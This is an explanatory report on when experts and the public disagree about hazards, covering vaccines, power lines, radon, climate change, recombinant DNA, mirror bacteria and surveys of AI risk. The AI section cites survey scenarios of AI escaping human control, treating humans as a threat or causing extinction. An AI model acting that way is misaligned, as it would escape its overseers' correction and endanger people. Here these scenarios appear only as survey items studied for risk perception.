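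The parents, like the Cumbrian farmers, had seen something the scientists had not. But the farmers' observations were direct evidence of whether the advice would work, while a parent watching one child cannot know what would have happened without the vaccine. The alarm began with a doctor writing in a respected journal, so it was not simply a public panic against expert advice. It also came two years after ministers reversed their position on beef, which gave parents some reason to discount official promises.

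#### Power lines

The alarm about power lines began in 1979, when Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near wires carrying high currents. Ten years later the journalist Paul Brodeur brought the subject to a wide audience in *The New Yorker*. Many people who lived near power lines came to believe that the lines were giving their children leukaemia.

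Later studies measured the magnetic fields inside homes. One by the US National Cancer Institute in 1997 compared 638 children who had leukaemia with 620 who did not, and found little evidence of a link. In 2000 Anders Ahlbom and colleagues combined nine studies and found no increase in leukaemia among the more than 99% of children whose average exposure was below 0.4 microteslas. The few above that level had about twice the usual risk.

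Even if the fields cause that doubling, they cause very little leukaemia. In a country where 500 children a year develop the disease and 0.6% of children live with the stronger fields, the fields would cause about 3 of the 500 cases. The doubling may instead come from something else, such as differences between the families who agreed to take part and those who refused. Nobody has found a convincing explanation of how such weak fields could cause cancer. The alarm overstated the danger, but researchers have not completely ruled out a small one.

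### Attempts to count

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of cases called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The agency describes most of the cases, including BSE, as "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody acted on them. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

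Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner then looked for such examples. They first published the results with Krayer von Krauss in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and returned to them for the agency's second volume. They collected 88 cases that some writer had called an unnecessary regulation. Only four met their test, which required that regulators had acted and that later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger did not exist.

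| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Electromagnetic fields |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

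The other three are a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The four do not include the alarms over MMR or power lines. All four began with scientists or officials, but this is weak evidence that the public raises fewer false alarms. Regulators rarely act on a fear that no scientist supports, so the definition excludes most alarms that come from the public alone.

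A false alarm can be a reasonable bet, as the swine flu case shows. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and the government's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine was linked to a rare nerve disease in about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 recipients. That implies 200 to 400 cases, compared with fewer than 40 at the normal rate.

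Congress had set aside $135 million for the vaccine. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, even a 4% chance of another pandemic would have justified the spending. The planning was weaker than the reasons for concern. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this option.

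Hansen and Tickner counted four baseless alarms out of 88, or 5%, and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their count can't support that conclusion, because if all the undecided and unregulated alarms also proved baseless, the figure would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they used questionable criteria to call many highly uncertain risks "real". Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

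The choice of cases is a more serious problem than how they were sorted. Hansen and Tickner started from lists compiled by critics of regulation, and a few authors supplied most of the examples. Some critics listed ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which are well-established dangers. Each mistaken example lowers the share of confirmed false alarms without showing how often regulators overreact. The agency's collections have the opposite bias, because the editors looked for warnings that people should have heeded. Neither source includes the many warnings that people ignored without harm.

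A count by the sociologist Allan Mazur avoids part of this problem. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them with decades of hindsight. Warnings from scientists at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. This is some evidence that expertise helps people raise the right alarms. But the 31 cases are divided among several kinds of source, so each kind has only a handful, and the list omits every warning that never became controversial.

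Nobody has made even this sort of count for official reassurances. Famous failures can't show how often reassurances are wrong, because inquiries mostly follow disasters. Suppose officials reassure the public about 1,000 hazards and are wrong about 20. If inquiries examine 15 of the failures and one of the successes, officials will have been wrong in 94% of the cases examined, but in only 2% of all cases.

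Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one reassurance and when to count it as wrong. Whitman's statement may have been roughly right about asbestos in outdoor air, but it had no data behind it for several other pollutants. British ministers called beef safe many times, which could count as one mistake or as hundreds. To calculate a reliable rate, someone would have to record official reassurances as they are made, decide in advance what would prove each one wrong, and check all of them years later, including the forgotten ones.

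## When have scientists been more alarmed than the public?

With some hazards, scientists struggle to make the public worry enough. Radon is an early example. Nuclear experts who rate reactors as safe still take radon seriously, and in the 1980s the US government ranked it among the worst environmental causes of cancer.

### Radon and hazardous waste

In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, asked roughly 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems, from oil spills to global warming. Separate groups ranked the problems by their risk of cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature, and losses such as damage to materials.

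According to the cancer group's report, part of the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), its members based their ranking on the agency's existing estimates of how many cancers each problem caused and did no new research. They met to discuss the estimates, sorted the problems into five categories of severity, and then ranked them within most of the categories.

In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, an EPA official who served on the task force, compared the staff's rankings with a public ranking of 15 problems based on opinion polls from 1984 to 1986.

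| Problem | EPA staff's rank for cancer | Estimated cancers per year | Public's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Not listed |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | 250, from four chemicals | 6 |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | 6,000 | 7 |
| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tied) | 3,500 to 6,500 | 10 |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | 1 (all chemical waste disposal) |
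| Active hazardous waste sites | 13 | Probably under 100 | 1 (all chemical waste disposal) |

Some of the staff's rankings depended more on judgment than on these numbers. Workers' exposure tied for first because the group thought the 20,000 or so substances workers might encounter must cause far more cancers than the four substances for which it had estimates. For inactive waste sites, the staff extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000. The group admitted that its ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific grounds".

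The difference in risk between radon and waste sites is probably real, though. The estimates for most chemicals came from animal tests, and the EPA calculated them as upper limits, while the radon estimate came from data on people. If the staff overstated one of the two dangers, it was more likely the danger from waste sites.

The staff also counted cancers across the whole country. A danger that adds little to a national total can still be serious for the few people exposed to it, such as mountain climbers or people living beside a leaking dump.

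The public's answers were also less confused than the ranking suggests. Allen reports that 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought there was toxic waste close enough to home to threaten their health. Most people seem to have understood that waste sites endanger only some places.

The task force ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1987) reports that *Unfinished Business* acknowledged some problems might rank low because the EPA was already working on them. Public pressure to clean up dumps may therefore have helped lower their rank on the staff's list. But the EPA was doing little about radon or other indoor air pollution, and its priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates.

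### Climate change and genetically modified food

The public ranked global warming last of the 15 problems on its list, while the EPA's staff considered it a high risk to nature. Allen thought people would rank it much higher once they knew more about it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worry about it "a great deal" rose from 25% in 2011 to 44% in March 2026.

Scientists and the public still disagree about the cause. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015) compared American adults with members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large society for scientists in every field.

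| Statement | Scientists who agreed | Public who agreed | More worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The climate is changing mostly because of human activity | 87% | 50% | Scientists |
| Climate change is a very serious problem | 77% | 33% (in 2013) | Scientists |
| Genetically modified food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | Public |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% | Public |

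The gap on seriousness is less certain than the others because the public's answer came from an earlier survey about "global warming". By 2015 the public's figure had risen to 46%, according to a later Pew Research Center report.

The same scientists were more worried than the public about the climate and much less worried about food, so a general tendency to worry can't explain both results. Reviews of the evidence have since supported their views on both subjects. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2023 that humans have "unequivocally" caused global warming. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed genetically modified crops in 2016 and found no good evidence that food from them was less safe than other food.

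Public opinion about the cause of warming has hardly moved. In March 2026, 48% of Americans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). A month later, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 59%. Question wording probably explains much of the difference. Leiserowitz and colleagues asked people to assume that warming is happening before choosing a cause, while Kennedy and Pula also offered "no solid evidence" and "not sure", and 29% chose one of these. Both figures are far below the 90% to 100% of climate scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet.

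People can worry about global warming without agreeing about its cause. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about it, so at least 7% were worried but did not think humans were mostly responsible.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials and devices with parts measured in billionths of a metre. Some manufacturers, for example, put tiny silver particles in food containers. In 2007 Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology researchers the same questions about nanotechnology. They chose the researchers from roughly 1,000 whose recent work other scientists had cited most.

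*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* reports that researchers were more worried than the public that nanotechnology would cause pollution and new health problems. The public was more worried about the other five risks in the survey: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs, and robots that copy themselves. The robots worried the fewest people, about one in ten of the public and one in twenty researchers, according to a summary by the US National Science Foundation.

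So the researchers were not more alarmed overall. They also expected more benefits than the public did, especially in medicine and environmental cleanup. An earlier Swiss comparison found the usual pattern, with experts seeing less risk in nanotechnology than laypeople, though it included only 46 experts. The choice of risks in a survey can affect which group looks more worried.

The researchers were mostly concerned about missing knowledge. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), Dietram Scheufele explains that scientists were saying "We don't know" rather than reporting known problems. A layperson who had not heard about the gaps in safety testing would have had no reason to worry about them.

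### Researchers who warned about their own work

#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. He intended to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other biologists feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer among people, so Berg put off the experiment.

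In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, some of whom had invented the new methods of combining DNA, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from viruses that cause tumours. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

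The public became alarmed later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents, most of them laypeople, spent months questioning scientists on both sides and then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

The feared harms did not appear. In 1979 government scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The US government had already begun to relax its rules, and thousands of laboratories have since used recombinant DNA without causing any known epidemic or outbreak of cancer. The early precautions can't explain this record, because most of it comes from the years after regulators relaxed them.

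Berg's group therefore overestimated the danger, but the pause was still reasonable. It delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months, and nobody then had the data to rule out a new infectious disease.

#### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

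Some scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should finish that work. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and some of its other predators might be unable to digest it. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form, so a mirror version could feed on them too.

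Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that safeguards would be enough. Even if scientists made the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, someone else could later engineer that dependence away. They also saw little benefit in creating mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted or funded.

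The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and thought scientists could build mirror organisms within 10 to 30 years, according to a Think Global Health article by two members of the group. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the lead author, Katarzyna Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells herself.

Mirror life was on the agenda in February 2025, when scientists returned to Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the recombinant DNA meeting. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on it that June, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating it. Scientists have since argued about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the structure that cells use to make proteins, could help produce long-lasting drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium.

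### Why did the usual gap reverse?

People may worry too little about some hazards because they do not dread them. Radon fits this explanation well because it is natural, it collects in familiar places like the home, and no company put it there. In EPA Journal, Peter Sandman, a professor of environmental journalism, argued that differences like these explain why people worry more about waste sites than about radon. Invisibility alone does not make a hazard less frightening, since people dread toxic chemicals in groundwater and radiation from reactors, which are also invisible.

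A lack of dread may also help explain why the public ranked global warming so low in the 1980s, when its effects seemed distant and it had no single culprit. Genetically modified food is the opposite case, since identifiable companies alter something people eat. But dread does not explain why scientists worried about nanotechnology and mirror bacteria before the public did. Both are unfamiliar and man-made, and a mirror bacterium could cause an uncontrollable catastrophe, so dread should have made the public worry first.

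A better explanation for nanotechnology is that scientists knew things the public had not yet heard. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists, regulators and campaigners were already debating the lack of safety research, but the media gave the debate little coverage. The same explanation fits recombinant DNA in 1974 and mirror bacteria in 2024, because few people outside biology had heard of either. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink, or even reverse, once the news spreads, as happened in Cambridge in 1976.

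Information explains less of the public's response to radon. When Maine sent pamphlets to people who had tested their homes, some with low readings paid to reduce them, while others with very high readings did nothing. In New Jersey, officials expected heavy news coverage to bring many requests for help, but researchers found that very few people had even considered testing.

A shortage of facts explains even less about public views on climate change. Some people do lack information, since only 54% of Americans know that most scientists think global warming is happening. But Kennedy and Pula found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought humans were mostly responsible for warming. Democrats were more likely to think so if they had more education, while education made no difference among Republicans. Kahan's theory that people reject dangers that threaten their group's standing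 fits this pattern better than a shortage of facts does.

Specialists might also overrate the dangers they study. In 1991 the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, made this charge about radon. It objected that the EPA relied heavily on studies of uranium miners, who had breathed mineral dust that homes do not contain. The objection was fair at the time, but researchers later answered it by studying ordinary homes. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies of more than 7,000 people with lung cancer and found that the risk of the disease rose in proportion to the radon in the home. In 2003 the EPA estimated that radon caused about 21,000 deaths a year in the United States, slightly above the range it gave in 1987. Most of those who died had smoked.

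The charge doesn't fit climate change well either. In Pew's 2015 comparison, 89% of earth scientists blamed human activity for climate change, hardly more than the 87% of scientists in all fields. It also doesn't fit nanotechnology, since the specialists were calmer than the public about most of its risks. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused damage like that from asbestos, which justified some of the specialists' concern.

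Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of scientists overrating a danger, but those who raised the alarm were mainly experts on DNA. Whether an altered gut bacterium could cause an epidemic was a question about infectious disease. Specialists in that subject met in 1977 and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause one. Adamala and colleagues avoided this gap in expertise by including immunologists and ecologists.

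Researchers who warn about their own field, as some AI researchers also do, usually have something to lose by it, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as self-interest. Adamala and colleagues add that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people persuaded by the argument would have signed the paper. It could have the same 38 signatories whether 38 scientists had studied the question and all become worried, or 100 had studied it and only 38 had. Further experiments on mirror molecules could show whether immune systems would fail to respond, but the most direct test would be to build the bacterium.

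## How do AI researchers and the public differ on AI risk?

Researchers have reached conflicting answers about whether AI experts or the public worry more about AI, largely because they measure worry differently. Some ask people to rate how harmful, worrying or good for society AI is, while others ask for the probability of a catastrophe. An AI researcher who expects AI to cure diseases, but sees a 5% chance that it will wipe out humanity, may well rate its overall effect as positive. A member of the public who expects lost jobs and fake videos, and considers extinction science fiction, will rate the effect as negative and put the chance of extinction at zero. The member of the public therefore gives AI the worse rating, even though the AI researcher thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

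### Ratings of 71 scenarios

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

Participants read short statements about what AI would do within ten years, such as "promotes innovation" or "destroys humanity". Each person judged 15 statements chosen at random from 71. They rated on six-point scales how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they considered it. The ratings were then converted to scores from −100 to +100, with 0 as the midpoint.

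| Average over all scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Personal risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall feeling | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in it. A likelihood score of +25 means that the average rating was a little above the middle of the scale, not that there was a 25% chance.

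Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much people's ratings of risk and benefit affected their overall opinion of AI. Benefit had about three times the weight of risk among the experts, but only twice the weight among the public. The same increase in perceived risk lowered a layperson's opinion almost twice as much as an expert's, so the two groups differed in how they weighed risk as well as how much of it they perceived.

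People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, as the toxicologists did with chemicals. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, which suggests that laypeople rely more on a general feeling about AI. But when the researchers compared scenarios instead of people, the correlation was almost the same in both groups (−0.52 and −0.53), so the experts were just as inclined as the public to rate riskier scenarios as less useful.

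The averages also hide some scenarios that worried the experts more.

| Scenario | Likelihood: experts, public | Personal risk: experts, public |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76, −20 | +31, +42 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24, +18 | +44, +57 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −47, −12 | +23, +39 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +91, +68 | +78, +68 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | +67, +13 | +62, +38 |

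The public rated the scenarios closest to an AI catastrophe higher than the experts did, while the experts rated crime and unfair treatment higher. Each person saw only 15 scenarios, so each score comes from about 25 experts and 230 laypeople, and small differences mean little.

The risk scores are also hard to interpret. Both groups rated AI that supervises people's private lives as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. They are very unlikely to have thought surveillance was worse than extinction, so they probably gave low risk ratings to things they did not expect to happen.

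Careless answers may explain part of the gap on the destruction of humanity. The public's feeling about that scenario averaged −43, compared with −81 for the experts, but few people can really feel only mildly negative about the end of humanity. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative, but the scores they report show the reverse.) Suppose the public agreed with the experts, but 46% of people answered at random, giving an average score of zero. The public's feeling score would then be about −44, and its likelihood score would be −41 instead of −76, which would account for more than half of the gap in likelihood. That much carelessness is unlikely, because the researchers removed people who rushed or failed an attention check, but a smaller amount would still make the public look more worried about extinction than it is.

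Random answers can't explain the gap on loss of control, because they would move the public's score from −24 towards zero, but not past it to +18.

The expert sample has weaknesses too. The researchers recruited experts partly through their own contacts, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. About 78% of the expert sample were men, compared with 48% of the public.

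### Hopes and worries in America and Britain

AI experts and the public disagree more sharply in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the report, explains in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that no definitive list of AI experts exists. Some of Pew's experts may therefore know a lot about AI and the law but little about how to train a model.

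| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

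AI researchers and the public differ most in their general outlook and hardly at all on some specific harms. A layperson who thinks AI will do more harm than good might agree with a researcher about fake news but disagree about whether better medicine will make up for it. Most people in both groups also worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

Men and women differed more among the experts than among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Female experts were still more positive than men in the public, so the large number of men in AI can't explain the whole gap between experts and the public. Education and income might explain some of it. Self-interest might too, since most of the experts expected to benefit from AI themselves.

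Experts' trust in companies also varied with where they worked. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. The gap in trust in companies resembles the affiliation effect among toxicologists, but it doesn't show that the groups disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Academics could distrust companies more and still give the same probability of a disaster.

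In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a similar question about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. In its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public figure is 25 points higher. The institute's public panel consists largely of unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier research, so the higher figure probably doesn't mean that Americans have become that much more optimistic about AI.

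O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compared some of their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of the researchers, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. But when choosing likely harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

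O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views on AI. About 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. So optimistic experts often think the risks are large but worth taking for the benefits.

### What probability do AI researchers give?

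AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers' predictions. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and describes the 2024 results as coming soon.

The 2023 results therefore remain the usual reference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report predictions by 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In response to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

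The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Reporting only the mean can make the field sound more worried than its typical member is, but the median alone leaves out the people who think a catastrophe is likely.

Some AI researchers object to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, and he declined.

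If many sceptics didn't answer the survey, the sample would overstate how worried the field is. Half of those who answered put the probability at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the field. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce this bias and compared response rates across groups. Those comparisons can show whether men and women, or academics and industry researchers, responded at different rates, but they can't directly reveal the opinions of people who never answered.

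O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers a single question about extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Malicious use was the most common worry, but just 10.6% named it. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs came next, and only 3.4% named existential risk.

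Their evidence shows that extinction isn't the first worry most AI researchers think of, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5%. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance could easily name misinformation as the bigger worry. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment separately from existential risk. Combining all these categories gives up to 12%, although some answers may appear in more than one category and some of these worries are far milder than extinction.

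The open question also doesn't measure how likely or severe people think each harm is, so a minister deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would still need probabilities. A better survey would ask about likelihood and severity, along with people's reasons. Assumptions about future AI may be one reason. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 5% of researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Disagreements about such assumptions, including between safety researchers and other AI experts, may matter more than the average answer.

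### The same probability question for both groups

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a median of 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 70%.

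The public was therefore less alarmed than the experts on this measure, even though it was gloomier about AI overall. One likely reason is that laypeople expect AI to improve more slowly, which gives them less reason to expect it to cause a disaster. In the institute's earlier survey that spring, the median expert expected AI to complete most eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median layperson expected this in 2037. Laypeople may also not have thought of the disasters the experts had in mind, which were most often cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

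This result concerns a much smaller disaster than an AI catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening the survival of the United States. The institute also asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimate of the chance of such a disaster by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's summary gives no public estimate, so we can't tell from it whether the public is also less alarmed about the largest disasters.

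For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another group of 272 experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would cause, and their figures sound far more alarming. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they considered 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce the risks over the next five years. But financial losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, as were more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Even if companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts thought five risks would stay above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.

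An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI could be thinking of a stock market crash. If a newspaper compared this figure with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, experts would seem to have become twice as worried, even though the two groups answered very different questions.

### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in wording also affect the probabilities researchers give when the outcome stays the same. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a version of the extinction question that named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general version. The version that names a cause should not get a higher probability, because AI could also cause extinction or disempowerment while under human control, for example if a government used it to build weapons. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier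 to imagine, much as the engineer who listed every possible leak from a waste repository made his listeners more afraid.

The public's answers can change far more. In research connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Later, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

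Either figure could misrepresent the public's real opinion. Many people use "5%" to mean "unlikely", and they have little reason to think about thousandths of a percent when filling in a blank box. But the examples may have pushed people towards very small numbers. The AI Impacts surveys also asked for percentages, so some researchers who answered 5% may have meant only that extinction was unlikely. Researchers are probably more used to small probabilities than the public is, though, so the effect on them might be smaller.

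Polls on AI extinction are difficult to compare because their questions differ. When pollsters asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. In 2023 YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose AI, compared with 55% who chose nuclear war. The 15% is the median probability estimate and the 17% is a share of people, so their similarity is a coincidence. Someone could choose AI from the list and still think extinction almost impossible.

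Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so their answers aren't a reliable guide to the public's view. The comparison with researchers is also inexact because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years after the researchers' survey.

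### Does the public dread AI?

A psychometric survey could help explain these differences by showing whether people rate AI as catastrophic, uncontrollable or poorly understood. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but they base this on earlier research and did not measure either quality.

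If they are right, AI would score high on part of the unknown-risk composite and part of the dread composite. Only the lack of control clearly predicts alarm, because people in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey rated hazards as *less* risky when they scored higher on unknown risk. The German ratings offer some indirect support, since the public rated an AI that humans can't control as both more likely and riskier than the experts did. But people who expect to lose control of AI in ten years don't necessarily feel that today's AI is uncontrollable.

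A single dread score for AI would also be hard to interpret. One respondent may think of a chatbot and another of an autonomous weapon, so their answers would differ even if they agreed about both. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Communications of the ACM that "AI isn't one thing". In a survey she worked on, 61% of British adults had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who receives welfare benefits.

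Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 Americans from Pew's 2024 survey into four groups by their views on AI. The most alarmed group contained 29% of them. People in the more concerned groups also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads as more serious. The reason is more likely that some people are readier to call things a problem, as some toxicologists were, than that the more concerned live near worse roads. If so, laypeople disagree about AI partly because they differ in how readily they see problems in general.

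Even if the public dreads AI, experts may describe the technology the same way but judge its risk differently, as the risk assessors did with nuclear power. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups to rate the same uses of AI on the same scales.

### Which group is more alarmed?

| Measure | More alarmed group | Did both groups answer the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | Public | Yes |
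| Misinformation and biased decisions | About equal | Yes |
| Rated likelihood of criminal misuse | Experts | Yes, but on a rating scale |
| Rated likelihood that AI escapes control or destroys humanity | Public | Yes, but on a rating scale |
| Probability of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | Experts | Yes |
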